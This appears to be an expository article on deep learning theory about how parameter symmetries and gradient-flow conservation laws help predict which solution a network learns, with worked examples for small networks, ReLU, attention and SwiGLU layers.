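# Symmetries and conserved quantities in gradient training as predictors of learned solutions

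## Why the training data do not settle which solution is learned

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is the search for weights that make the function's outputs match a set of examples. Usually a great many settings of the weights match the examples equally well, and some of them give different outputs on inputs outside the examples. One line of research in deep learning theory tries to predict which setting training will reach. It starts from the network's symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave its function the same, and from conserved quantities, which stay constant as training changes the weights. Researchers can often work out both on paper.

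In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list the ingredients of training. The architecture is the formula that turns an input and the weights into an output. The task is to minimize the loss, a single number that is low when the outputs are close to the right answers. The other ingredients are the data, the learning rule and the starting weights. Researchers can inspect all of these and record every weight at every moment, but prediction is hard because the ingredients interact in complicated ways.

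The standard learning rule is gradient descent. For each weight, the computer works out how steeply the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. The list of these slopes is the gradient, written ∇L. Then all the weights take a small step against it:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

and the procedure repeats, often millions of times. The number η is the step size, or learning rate. If η shrinks towards zero, the jumps merge into a smooth path downhill that obeys the equation dw/dt = −∇L(w). This idealized form of training is gradient flow. Nobody trains a real network with infinitely small steps, but one can sometimes solve the equations of gradient flow by hand, and theorists therefore begin there.

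### Many ways to fit the same examples

An interpolating solution is a setting of the weights that fits the training data exactly. A model with more weights than examples generally has infinitely many interpolating solutions, and *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression* (2025) notes that they vary in how well they do on new data.

Suppose the model f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained on a single example, with input (1, 2) and correct output 5. The weights (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 0) all fit this example exactly, because each satisfies w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. On the new input (1, 0), however, they output 1, 3 and 5 respectively, and nothing in the training example favours one of these answers over the others.

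Large networks have this freedom to an extreme degree. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) recalls two results of Zhang and colleagues. Large networks reach zero training error even when the labels are random, and a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions. A network with that much freedom could fit every training example and still give nonsense on the next input. Fitting the training data therefore does not by itself explain why networks often do well on new inputs.

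*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) distinguishes two ways of selecting a solution. In classical regularization, the modeller adds a penalty for complexity and accepts a somewhat worse fit in exchange for a simpler model. In the other, training ends at one of many models that all fit perfectly, without giving up any fit. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some interpolating solutions rather than others without an explicit penalty that favours them. For example, the gradient in the two-weight model is always a multiple of the training input (1, 2), so the weights can move only along that direction, and gradient flow from (0, 0) ends at (1, 2), the shortest weight vector that fits. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the general rule that, for squared error in a linear model with too few examples to determine the weights, gradient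 flow from the origin selects the shortest interpolating solution.

### The smallest network with a symmetry

The two-weight model above multiplies each weight by an input. Networks with layers also multiply weights by one another, and that changes the picture. The smallest such network takes one number in and gives one number out:

f(x) = uvx

The weight v acts first and u acts on the result. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023), in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, use this network as their first example. Suppose the training example is x = 1 with correct output 1. The network fits it when uv = 1. With the loss L = ½(uv − 1)², gradient flow moves the weights as follows:

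du/dt = −(uv − 1)v

dv/dt = −(uv − 1)u

Both weights change throughout training, but one combination of them does not. Differentiating u² − v² with respect to time gives

d(u² − v²)/dt = 2u·du/dt − 2v·dv/dt = −2(uv − 1)uv + 2(uv − 1)uv = 0

The two terms cancel whatever the values of u and v. The cancellation does not depend on the training example either. With other data, or another smooth loss, some other number takes the place of (uv − 1), but it is the same number in both equations and the terms cancel as before. A function of the weights that gradient flow holds fixed in this way, whatever the training data, is a conserved quantity. (Larger networks have conserved quantities too, and there is a general method for deriving them.)

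This one fact is enough to predict where training ends. Write h for the starting value of u² − v². At the end of training the weights must satisfy two equations, uv = 1 and u² − v² = h. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, solve them for positive starting weights:

u = √((h + √(h² + 4)) / 2), v = 1/u

If training starts at (0.5, 0.5), then h = 0 and it ends at (1, 1). A start at (3, 3) also has h = 0 and ends at the same point, approaching from the other side. A start at (2, 1) has h = 4 − 1 = 3, and the formula gives an endpoint of about (1.817, 0.550). A blog post by the Stanford AI Lab explains that the conserved quantity confines the weights to a hyperbola. Where both weights are positive, each hyperbola crosses the curve uv = 1 exactly once, and gradient flow moves along the hyperbola towards that crossing.

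One can calculate the final weights to any precision from the starting weights alone, without simulating training.

### Choosing weights and choosing functions

This prediction also has no consequence for behaviour. The networks at (1, 1) and (1.817, 0.550) both have uv = 1, so both compute f(x) = x on every input, whether or not it is in the training data.

The data do not settle the solution because the network has a symmetry. Multiplying u by any nonzero number g and dividing v by g leaves the product uv, and therefore the output on every input, unchanged. Parameter symmetry here means what *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) calls functional symmetry, a change of the weights that leaves the function computed by the network exactly the same. The orbit of a weight setting is the set of all settings that symmetries can reach from it. In the example,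 the orbit of (1, 1) is the whole curve uv = 1, which contains every interpolating solution. *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2022) describes such a curve as a valley floor in the loss landscape and uses the conserved quantity, here u² − v², as a coordinate along it.

The model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ behaves in the opposite way. Adding any multiple of (2, −1) to its weights leaves the output on the training input (1, 2) unchanged, because 2·1 − 1·2 = 0. As the weights move from (1, 2) to (3, 1) to (5, 0), the training loss stays at zero, but the output on (1, 0) rises from 1 to 5. Nguyen and Montúfar call a symmetry that preserves the loss a loss symmetry and one that preserves the function a functional symmetry. Every functional symmetry is a loss symmetry, but not the other way round. The distinction matters because moving along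 a flat direction in the training loss may leave the function unchanged or may lead to a network that acts differently, and the training loss is the same in both cases.

Which solution training selects therefore depends on both where on an orbit the weights end up and which orbit they end up on. The orbit determines which of the functions that fit the data the network computes. (Different orbits can occasionally give the same function, when the known symmetries do not relate all the weights that compute it.) Only the choice between functions changes behaviour. Marcotte and colleagues call conservation laws a "weak" form of implicit bias. The term fits the network uvx, where the data already fix the outputs and the law determines exactly which weights produce them.

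The position on an orbit can still matter. Under gradient flow, the product uv changes at a speed proportional to u² + v², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 3.61 at (1.817, 0.550). If both networks were now trained on new data, the second network's function would start to change about 1.8 times as fast as the first's. Both would still arrive at the same function in this small example, but in larger networks, such differences at the start of training can change which function the network learns, which is why conserved quantities might predict behaviour.

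### What depends on the choice between functions

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fit the training strings. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many closing as opening brackets. The nesting rule also requires the brackets to close in a proper order, as in a well-formed formula. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so the labels could not favour either rule. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same type.

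The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 strings for which the two rules give different answers. These strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in an improper order, such as starting with a closing bracket. Of the 270 networks, 66 labelled all of them true, which is pure counting. Another 28 followed the nesting rule on at least 90% of them. A group of 18 went by whether the first bracket was an opening one, a shortcut nobody had designed into the task. They did not rely on it for ordinary strings, where it would have reduced their accuracy. The rest lay in between.

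These outcomes depended partly on architecture. Of the 66 counting networks, 61 had a single layer and none had two. When the researchers trained LSTMs, an older design that reads a string one symbol at a time, every one of them scored above 60% by the nesting rule. Architecture therefore rules out some functions, but it does not determine which of the rest is learned. With everything else equal, a different random seed for the starting weights or for the order of the examples could shift accuracy on the test strings by more than 90 percentage points. The networks were tiny, with at most about 153,000 weights for the transformers, and the researchers had made the task ambiguous on purpose, so the experiment does not show how often large models split in this way. It does show that networks can perform equally well in training and on ordinary held-out tests yet behave in opposite ways on other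 inputs.

This is a problem for safety. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *You Are What You Eat* that most current methods for making AI systems behave as intended work by shaping the training data. Developers fine-tune a model on chosen examples or on human judgements of its answers. If the data do not determine which function the model learns, these methods do not determine it either. Two models might both refuse every harmful request in training but respond differently to a request in an unfamiliar form. In a standard example, which Levine retells, researchers trained a video game agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to move right, but this became visible only when the researchers moved the coin.

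Li and colleagues separated the bracket networks with 1,000 test strings, which they could write because they knew both rules beforehand. For a widely used language model, nobody has a list of the rules it might have learned, so nobody knows which inputs would separate them. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue in a position paper that evaluation must therefore be combined with an understanding of how training produces one internal structure rather than another.

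Levine writes that researchers currently observe which behaviour gradient descent selects on unfamiliar inputs after the fact, rather than predict it. He poses a one-dimensional version of the coin game as an open problem, asking how likely a two-layer network is to learn "move right" instead of "go to the coin". A theorem covers linear models, but the question remains open for finite-width networks with two or more neurons. No known study derives a safety-relevant disposition of a language model, such as a stable tendency to refuse harmful requests, from a symmetry or a conservation law.

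There is a procedure for predicting the learned solution, and its first steps have already been applied to the network uvx. One lists the symmetries of the architecture, derives the quantities that gradient flow conserves, and solves for the endpoint using their starting values and the requirement that the network fit the data. For classifiers that continue training long after they fit the data, one instead looks at how far the least certain example lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. One then corrects for the finite steps, noisy gradients and, often, weight decay of real optimizers. Before comparing the prediction with trained networks, one has to set aside differences that are only movements along a symmetry orbit. If the prediction still distinguishes between functions, one can test it on inputs where those functions disagree.

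## Listing a network's symmetries

The symmetry of uvx is easy to see. To list those of a larger network, one checks each component for a change to some weights that a change to others cancels. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) proves that a component's symmetry carries over to the whole network if the rest of the network depends on the changed weights only through that component's output. Even very large networks repeat a few kinds of component, so the list stays short.

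### Hidden neurons

A hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a fixed function σ, the activation. A layer of h such neurons contributes

f(x) = u₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + u_h σ(w_h·x + b_h)

where w_j holds the incoming weights of neuron j, b_j its bias and u_j its outgoing weights. The order of the terms in a sum does not matter. Two neurons can therefore trade places, provided all their weights move with them:

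(w_i, b_i, u_i) ↔ (w_j, b_j, u_j)

Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged for any activation that all the neurons share. A layer of h neurons has h! orderings, which is more than 10^1166 for 512 neurons.

Some activations are odd, meaning that σ(−z) = −σ(z). The S-shaped function tanh is the usual example. Here one can flip the sign of everything attached to a neuron, and the two minus signs cancel:

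(w, b, u) → (−w, −b, −u)

Each neuron can flip independently of the others, so 512 neurons give another factor of 2^512, or about 10^154.

The activation ReLU outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. It satisfies σ(az) = aσ(z) for every positive a, which permits the rescaling

(w, b, u) → (aw, ab, u/a), with a > 0

*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts one independent scaling factor per neuron in a layer, in addition to the possible orderings of the neurons. The rescaling is not a symmetry for tanh or the similar sigmoid function, because doubling their input does not double their output.

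### Normalization, softmax and products of matrices

A normalization layer brings its inputs to a standard size. Batch normalization, for instance, subtracts the mean over a batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation. If z = w·x + b is the input to such a layer, then

(w, b) → (aw, ab), with a > 0

multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by a and changes nothing. No other weight has to compensate.

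Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by the formula softmax(z)_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j). Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, call the resulting symmetry a translation. If the scores are z = Wx, one can add the same vector g to every row of W:

W_i → W_i + g, for every row i

Every score then rises by g·x, and the factor e^(g·x) cancels from the fraction.

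Where two matrices follow each other with no activation between them, as in W₂W₁x, any invertible matrix G can go in the middle:

(W₂, W₁) → (W₂G⁻¹, GW₁)

With h neurons between the matrices, G has h² free entries. The network uvx is the case h = 1.

Transformers contain such products in their attention heads, the components that let each position in a text draw on other positions. A head scores how relevant position n is to position m by multiplying a query x_m W_Q with a key x_n W_K. Softmax turns the scores into weights for an average over positions, and the average then passes through a value matrix W_V and an output matrix W_O. The function depends only on the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O, so each head allows

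(W_Q, W_K) → (W_Q G, W_K(G⁻¹)ᵀ)

(W_V, W_O) → (W_V H, H⁻¹W_O)

for any invertible G and H. The heads can also trade places, because the layer adds up their outputs. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, recall a theorem that these changes are the complete list for a plain attention layer, apart from a negligible set of exceptional weights.

### Discrete, continuous and data-dependent symmetries

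Reorderings and sign flips are discrete, with no intermediate steps, so they place separate copies of a solution in distant parts of weight space. Rescalings, translations and invertible matrices are continuous symmetries, the only kind that can yield conserved quantities. One can apply them in arbitrarily small amounts, so they extend a single solution into a connected curve or surface of solutions.

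All of these are functional symmetries. The survey by Zhao and colleagues gives an example of a loss symmetry that is not functional. If the loss of a linear network Wx depends only on dot products between its outputs, rotating all the outputs together changes them but not the loss.

Other parameter changes preserve the outputs only on a particular set of inputs. Consider a network with two sigmoid neurons and a single number as input, f(x) = u₁σ(v₁x) + u₂σ(v₂x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). When u₁ = u₂ = 1 and v₁ = v₂ = 0, the network outputs 1 everywhere. Raising v₂ to ln 3, about 1.1, increases the second neuron's contribution at x = 1 from 0.5 to 0.75, and lowering u₁ to 0.5 cancels the increase exactly. The output at x = 1 is still 1, but at x = 2 it is 1.15 and at x = −1 it is 0.5.

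*Discovering Symmetries* generalizes this construction. The general version preserves the outputs on k inputs by holding the incoming weights of k neurons fixed, changing any other neuron, and solving for the outgoing weights of the k neurons that restore the outputs. The layer must have more than k neurons, and the responses of the k chosen neurons to the k inputs must be linearly independent. A wide layer and a small dataset therefore allow a large family of changes that preserve the outputs on all the training data but alter the function elsewhere.

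### Symmetries in only part of weight space

ReLU networks have further symmetries that depend on the current weights. Suppose a neuron in the second hidden layer has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias. Its inputs come from other ReLUs and are never negative, so its weighted sum is always negative. The neuron therefore outputs 0 for every network input and is called dead. Its outgoing weights can take any values without changing the network's function, and its incoming weights can vary as long as the sum stays negative. The rescaling rule accounts for only one free parameter in this neuron, although all its weights can vary in this way.

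If the incoming weights and the bias are all positive, the neuron is always active and passes its sum on unchanged. Two such neurons in one layer behave like part of a linear network, so an invertible 2×2 matrix can mix them as long as both stay active. This gives four free parameters, compared with two from rescaling.

*Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) describes several such mechanisms. For example, if two neurons in consecutive layers are never active together, a small change to the weight between them has no effect, because either the earlier neuron outputs 0 or the later one still outputs 0 after the change. In the paper's experiments with random starting weights, the probability that a network has no hidden symmetry fell towards 0 with depth and rose towards 1 as the width and the number of inputs grew together. A reply to the forum post *PSA*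 adds a geometric case. The graph of a ReLU network with one input is made of straight pieces, and if two neighbouring pieces have the same slope, the joint between them can slide along the line until it meets the next joint.

A list made from the architecture alone misses all of these local symmetries, because it relies on identities such as σ(az) = aσ(z), which hold for every setting of the weights. A neuron is dead only at some settings, and local symmetries can appear or vanish during training.

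A neuron may also be inactive on the training data but active on other inputs. Changing its outgoing weights then doesn't affect the training loss, but it does change the network's behavior on new inputs that activate the neuron. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, identify three sources of such data-dependent freedom: activations in a layer that are linearly dependent over the dataset, gradients passed back to a layer that are linearly dependent, and ReLUs that fire on the same examples. For instance, if one neuron's activation is always twice another's on the data, one can add c to the first neuron's outgoing weight and subtract 2c from the second's without changing the outputs on that data. Because networks with equal loss can have different outputs, the researchers measure the squared difference between outputs,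 though only on the training inputs.

Whether a list of symmetries is complete depends on the activation function. For tanh networks, sign flips and reorderings of neurons are the only symmetries, under mild conditions. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) shows that ReLU networks also have symmetries that span three or more layers. It describes them all by translating networks into formulas of a logic with truth values between 0 and 1.

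### What modern architectures remove

Many of the continuous symmetries above disappear in current language models. The activations GELU and SiLU look like smoothed versions of ReLU, but σ(az) = aσ(z) no longer holds for them, and a layer that uses them loses its rescalings. Many recent models use a gated layer called SwiGLU, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums and applies SiLU to only one of them:

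u · SiLU(g·x) · (w·x)

The factor w·x is linear, so the rescaling (w, u) → (aw, u/a) is a symmetry for any nonzero a, with the gate weights g held fixed. In *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) accordingly find conserved quantities for SwiGLU layers but none for plain GELU or SiLU layers.

Positional encodings give a transformer each word's position in the text. The original sinusoidal encoding adds a fixed vector to each input and does not change the symmetries. Rotary encoding (RoPE), which is now common, rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. The score becomes x_m W_Q R W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ, where the rotation R depends on the distance m − n. A matrix G now cancels only if it commutes with every such rotation. Because RoPE rotates coordinates in pairs, G can only rotate and scale each pair. *Functional Equivalence in Attention*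 proves that these are the only remaining symmetries between query and key. For a head of size 128, they have 128 free parameters instead of 16,384. RoPE does not affect the symmetries between the value and output matrices.

Grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head, reduces the count further. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts one set of free numbers per group instead of one per head. With 32 query heads of size 128 in 8 groups, RoPE and grouping together reduce the free numbers between queries and keys from 524,288 to 1,024.

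Biases mostly restrict the form a symmetry can take. A symmetry that rescales a neuron's weights must also rescale its bias. For attention, *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) rescales the query, key and value biases together with their matrices. A key bias can also add a symmetry. Without RoPE, changing this bias shifts all the scores for a given query by the same amount, and softmax cancels the shift. RoPE breaks this symmetry by making the shift depend on position.

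### Searching for unknown symmetries

Deriving symmetries by hand requires someone to spot the cancellation. The method in *Discovering Symmetries* searches for it instead. It trains an auxiliary neural network that takes the weights θ, a batch of data X and a matrix g specifying a change, and outputs new weights. The training objective is a weighted sum of five penalties:

γ₁L_invariance + γ₂L_comp + γ₃L_assoc + γ₄L_scale + γ₅L_div

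The invariance term is the average squared rate at which the outputs change as the weights start to move in the proposed direction. The composition term compares two changes in a row with the single change given by their product, and L_assoc makes the same comparison for infinitesimal changes. Leaving the weights alone would satisfy all three, so L_scale penalizes movements smaller or larger than a chosen size. L_div discourages duplicates when the search looks for several directions at once.

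In small linear and ReLU networks, the search recovered directions of the known symmetries. In a sigmoid network, it learned compensating changes like those in the two-neuron example without being given the formula. The weights moved by a median of 12%. In the median run, 95% of tests on the protected input had errors below 0.005% of the typical output size, but on fresh inputs that bound was 11%.

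The researchers also applied the method to Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They changed one neuron in one layer and adjusted others to preserve the model's outputs on a passage of 16 tokens (words or pieces of words). The selected weights moved by only 0.069%, and the outputs changed about 129 times less than under a random edit of similar size. On other text, the same edit caused an error about 15 times as large as on the original passage, but still tiny.

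The search therefore finds approximate symmetries, and the new ones hold only for a particular batch, not for the function. For tanh and GELU networks, only two of five runs met all the accuracy requirements. The researchers choose beforehand which weights may move and how many directions to look for, so finding no more symmetries does not prove that a list is complete. How many symmetries most architectures have is still unknown.

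### A worked list for a small transformer block

One example is a block that works on vectors of length 8. It has two attention heads of size 4 with RoPE, followed by a SwiGLU layer of 16 neurons. It has no biases, and it divides the vector by its root mean square before each of these two parts. The attention matrices hold 4 × 64 = 256 weights and the SwiGLU layer holds 3 × 128 = 384, for a total of 640.

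| Component | Allowed change | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key matrices | Rotate and stretch each of 2 coordinate pairs per head | 2 × 4 = 8 free numbers |
| Value and output matrices | Any invertible 4×4 matrix per head | 2 × 16 = 32 free numbers |
| SwiGLU neurons | Scale w by a and u by 1/a | 16 free numbers |
| Order of the heads | Swap them | 2 orderings |
| Order of the SwiGLU neurons | Any reordering | 16!, about 2 × 10^13 orderings |

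At typical weights, 56 of the 640 directions in weight space therefore leave the function unchanged. Without RoPE there would be 80.

Several symmetries in the general catalogue do not apply to this block. The normalization steps contribute no scale symmetry because their input is a running sum that includes earlier blocks' outputs, so scaling one block's weights does not scale the whole sum. The translation symmetry requires a matrix whose outputs go directly into softmax, but here the softmax inputs are products of queries and keys. Rotating the SwiGLU activations before the next matrix multiplies them is not a symmetry either. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which uses symmetries to find versions of a model that still work when stored at low precision, notes that the weights cannot fully absorb such a rotation.

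One more symmetry appears only when such blocks form a complete model. Rotating a vector does not change its root-mean-square size, so one can rotate the vectors that pass between blocks and adjust every matrix that reads or writes them to compensate, including those at the model's input and output. For vectors with 8 entries, this adds 28 free numbers, shared by the whole model.

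## Deriving, counting and checking the conserved quantities

A continuous symmetry always restricts how gradient flow can move the weights. Often, though not always, the restriction adds up to a conserved quantity.

### From a symmetry to a conserved quantity

Write θ for the list of all the weights, and suppose a continuous symmetry moves them along a path θ(s) that starts at θ(0) = θ. The loss is the same at every point of this path, so its derivative along the path is zero. At s = 0 the chain rule gives

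∇L(θ) · χ(θ) = 0, where χ(θ) = dθ(s)/ds at s = 0

The vector χ is the direction in which the symmetry starts to move the weights, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Gradient flow moves the weights along −∇L, so they always move perpendicular to χ.

A conserved quantity requires one more condition. If χ is itself the gradient of some function h, then

dh/dt = ∇h · dθ/dt = −χ · ∇L = 0

and h keeps its starting value. In the network uvx, the symmetry (u, v) → (eˢu, e⁻ˢv) has the direction χ = (u, −v). This is the gradient of ½(u² − v²), which is the conserved quantity found earlier, up to a factor of ½. The training data play no part in the argument, because a functional symmetry leaves the loss unchanged on every dataset.

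Nguyen and Montúfar give a test for whether χ is a gradient. For every pair of weights i and j, the derivative of χ_i with respect to θ_j must equal the derivative of χ_j with respect to θ_i, because the second derivatives of a smooth function do not depend on their order. If this holds for every pair, a suitable h exists at least in a neighbourhood of the current weights.

The continuous symmetries of common components pass the test as follows. In the last row, the columns of V contain the incoming weights of the hidden neurons, the columns of U contain their outgoing weights, and M is any symmetric matrix.

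| Symmetry | Direction χ | Conserved quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Translation: add s to one column of the matrix before a softmax | 1 for every weight in the column | Sum of the column |
| Scale: multiply (w, b) before a normalization layer | (w, b) | ‖w‖² + b² |
| Rescaling of a ReLU neuron | (w, b, −u) | ‖w‖² + b² − ‖u‖² |
| Matrix between two linear layers, UVᵀx | (UM, −VM) | Every entry of UᵀU − VᵀV |

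Kunin and colleagues describe the first three conserved quantities geometrically. A conserved sum confines the weights to a plane, a conserved norm to a sphere, and a conserved balance to a hyperbola. Linear layers have more conservation laws than ReLU layers. The diagonal entries of UᵀU − VᵀV are the balances of individual neurons, and the other entries compare the overlap between two neurons' incoming weights with the overlap between their outgoing weights.

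Kunin and colleagues also offer a formula, h = θ · χ, valid under an extra condition, but it does not give every conserved quantity. Nguyen and Montúfar's counterexample is the network w₁e^(2w₂)x, whose output is unchanged when s is added to w₂ and w₁ is multiplied by e^(−2s). The direction of this symmetry is (−2w₁, 1), both cross-derivatives are zero, and the conserved quantity is w₂ − w₁². The formula instead gives w₂ − 2w₁², which changes during training.

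### Why this is not Noether's theorem

In physics, Noether's theorem derives conservation laws from symmetries. For example, momentum is conserved because the laws of motion are the same everywhere. The theorem applies to systems with a Lagrangian, a function of position and velocity that in simple cases equals kinetic energy minus potential energy. Such a system follows a path that makes the integral of the Lagrangian over time stationary, and forces determine its acceleration. In gradient flow, the slope of the loss determines the velocity directly, so there is no inertia and no Lagrangian for the theorem to apply to.

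Tanaka and Kunin (2021), in *Noether's Learning Dynamics*, recover the connection by giving the weights a mass m and a friction μ:

m · d²θ/dt² + μ · dθ/dt = −∇L

This equation does have a Lagrangian, and it is less artificial than it looks. Gradient descent with a small step size η follows it closely, with m = η/2 and μ = 1. Now write C = χ · dθ/dt for the speed of the weights along the symmetry. Taking the dot product of the equation with χ removes the loss and leaves

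m · dC/dt + μC = m · (dχ/dt) · (dθ/dt)

C is constant when there is no friction and the right-hand side is zero, which is Noether's theorem. With friction, C decays to zero. As the mass shrinks to zero, the equation reduces to C = 0, which means gradient flow never moves along χ. Nguyen and Montúfar point out that this limit gives no general criterion for which symmetries have a function h, so the cross-derivative test is still necessary.

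A symmetry can give a conserved quantity in one setting but not in the other. Without friction, a rotational symmetry conserves angular momentum because rotating all the weights does not change their kinetic energy. Scaling the weights does change it, which Tanaka and Kunin call kinetic symmetry breaking, so a scale symmetry does not give Noether's conserved quantity. Under gradient flow, a scale symmetry conserves the norm, while a rotational symmetry may conserve nothing.

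### Four symmetries and three laws

Nguyen and Montúfar demonstrate this with the network UVᵀx, where U and V are 2×2 matrices with eight weights in total. The invertible 2×2 matrix that can go between U and Vᵀ has four free numbers, so there are four independent symmetry directions. Two stretch one hidden neuron each, one mixes the two neurons symmetrically, and one rotates them into each other. The two stretches and the symmetric mixing yield the three distinct entries of UᵀU − VᵀV.

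The rotation fails the test. It moves U₁₁ at the rate U₁₂ and U₁₂ at the rate −U₁₁. If these rates were the derivatives of some function h, differentiating h first by U₁₁ and then by U₁₂ would give 1, while the opposite order would give −1, but the two must be equal. Such an h is also impossible because moving along its gradient would always increase it, yet a full rotation returns the weights to their starting point, where h must have its original value.

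Even if χ fails the test, a conserved quantity may still exist, because χ multiplied by some function of the weights might pass. For example, if a loss on two weights depends only on the distance of (θ₁, θ₂) from the origin, the rotation (−θ₂, θ₁) fails the test, but dividing it by θ₁² + θ₂² gives the gradient of the angle. Gradient flow moves straight along a ray, so it conserves the angle, although no continuous, single-valued angle can be defined all the way around the circle.

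No similar conserved quantity exists for the rotation in the 2×2 network. A car cannot move directly sideways, but a driver can shift it sideways into a parking space by alternating between two permitted movements, and the weights can move along the rotation in the same way. Suppose we train briefly on one example and then on another, then undo each stretch in the same order by choosing labels that reverse the gradient. If the stretches have a short length ε, the weights end up displaced from their starting point by order ε², and this displacement can have a component along the rotation. A conserved quantity must stay constant under training on any data, so none can record the angle.

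Without the missing law, the endpoint is only partly determined. Suppose the network learns to multiply its input by a number α. Nguyen and Montúfar solve for all the endpoints that satisfy both UVᵀ = αI and the three laws. These endpoints all compute the same function, and they form a family in which U and V can be turned by the same arbitrary rotation or reflection. The laws determine the singular values of both matrices, which are the factors by which they stretch space, but not the angle.

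### Counting every law

A list of known conservation laws may be incomplete. Marcotte and colleagues give a procedure for counting all the independent laws without first listing the symmetries. Laws are independent if their gradients are linearly independent at every setting of the weights. Without this condition the count would be infinite, because if h is conserved, so are h² and h³.

The procedure starts from the combinations of weights through which the function depends on them. For a two-layer linear network these are the entries of UVᵀ, and for a two-layer ReLU network they are the products u_j v_jᵀ, one matrix per neuron. The gradients of these combinations span all the directions in which some dataset could push the weights. Next come the directions that alternating between two pushes can produce. For vector fields A and B, the Lie bracket

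[A, B](θ) = ∂A(θ)B(θ) − ∂B(θ)A(θ)

gives this leftover displacement, up to sign, where ∂A is the matrix of derivatives of A. One adds the brackets, recomputes the number of independent directions, and repeats until it stops growing. The number of laws is the number of weights minus the final number of directions.

The 2×2 network has eight weights and four directions of training, which leaves four symmetries. One round of brackets adds a fifth direction and a second round adds none, so there are 8 − 5 = 3 laws. Nguyen and Montúfar prove that the number of symmetries minus the number of laws equals the number of directions the brackets add, provided these numbers are constant near the given weights.

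For two-layer ReLU networks without biases, taking brackets adds no new directions at typical weights. A network with n outputs, m inputs and r hidden neurons has (n + m)r weights, and training can move them in (n + m − 1)r independent directions. This leaves r independent conserved quantities, so the r neuron balances are the complete list. For two-layer linear networks, Marcotte and colleagues prove that UᵀU − VᵀV contains every conservation law, but its entries are not always independent. When the matrix formed by stacking U on V has the largest rank k that its shape allows, there are k(2r + 1 − k)/2 independent laws. With 10 inputs, 10 outputs and 100 hidden neurons, UᵀU − VᵀV has 5,050 distinct entries but gives only 1,810 independent laws. The network has 2,000 weights, so training can move them in 190 independent directions.

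It is harder to prove that the known laws are complete for deeper networks. For deeper linear and ReLU networks, Marcotte and colleagues counted the laws by computer on small examples and found no new ones, which is evidence but not a proof. Nguyen and Montúfar prove completeness for deep networks whose activation raises its input to a power p, provided that only finitely many parameter settings compute the same function, up to rescalings and reorderings. In these networks, doubling a neuron's incoming weights multiplies its output by 2ᵖ, so the conserved quantity is ‖w‖² + b² − p‖u‖². For deep linear networks with square matrices, they have only an upper bound on the number of laws. Three layers of 10×10 matrices have 110 known laws, and the bound is 200.

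### Attention, gated layers and mixtures of experts

Language models combine attention with gated layers and normalization, and the theory covers these parts better than the full model. In *Transformative or Conservative?*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) found all the conservation laws of a single attention layer. They also showed that a skip connection, which adds a block's input to its output, does not change the block's laws, so the laws that involve only one block's weights can be found by studying that block alone. This leaves open whether any laws combine the weights of several blocks.

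For an attention layer with several heads, each head conserves the entries of

W_QᵀW_Q − W_KᵀW_K and W_VᵀW_V − W_O W_Oᵀ

Tran and colleagues tried to prove that the known conservation laws are the only ones. Nguyen and Montúfar found that this proof omits the step showing that every remaining solution is a function of the known laws, and they supplied a different proof. Their proof holds at typical weights and also covers grouped-query attention. In that case, the conserved quantity is the difference between the sum of W_QᵀW_Q over a group of query heads and the W_KᵀW_K of the key head they share. The separate difference for each query head is no longer conserved.

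Rotary encoding leaves only one law between queries and keys for each pair of coordinates, the difference between the squared sizes of the matching query and key columns. A head of size 128 therefore has 64 such laws instead of 8,256. Half of its 128 remaining symmetries are rotations, which again contribute no laws. Nguyen and Montúfar's proof does not extend to rotary encoding, so completeness here rests on Tran and colleagues' argument.

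A single neuron uσ(z) with z = w · x shows how the balance fails in plain GELU and SiLU layers, which lack the rescaling symmetry. Under gradient flow, ‖w‖² − u² changes at a rate proportional to

u(zσ′(z) − σ(z))

For ReLU, the bracket is zero at every z except the kink at 0. For GELU, it equals z² times the height of the standard bell curve at z. This product is about 0.24 at z = 1 but only 0.002 at z = 4, so a GELU neuron with large inputs nearly conserves its balance, although no exact law exists. A SwiGLU neuron keeps the rescaling symmetry between its linear weights w and its outgoing weights u, so it conserves ‖u‖² − ‖w‖² exactly, but its gate weights do not appear in any law.

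These results give a count for the small transformer block whose symmetries the previous section listed.

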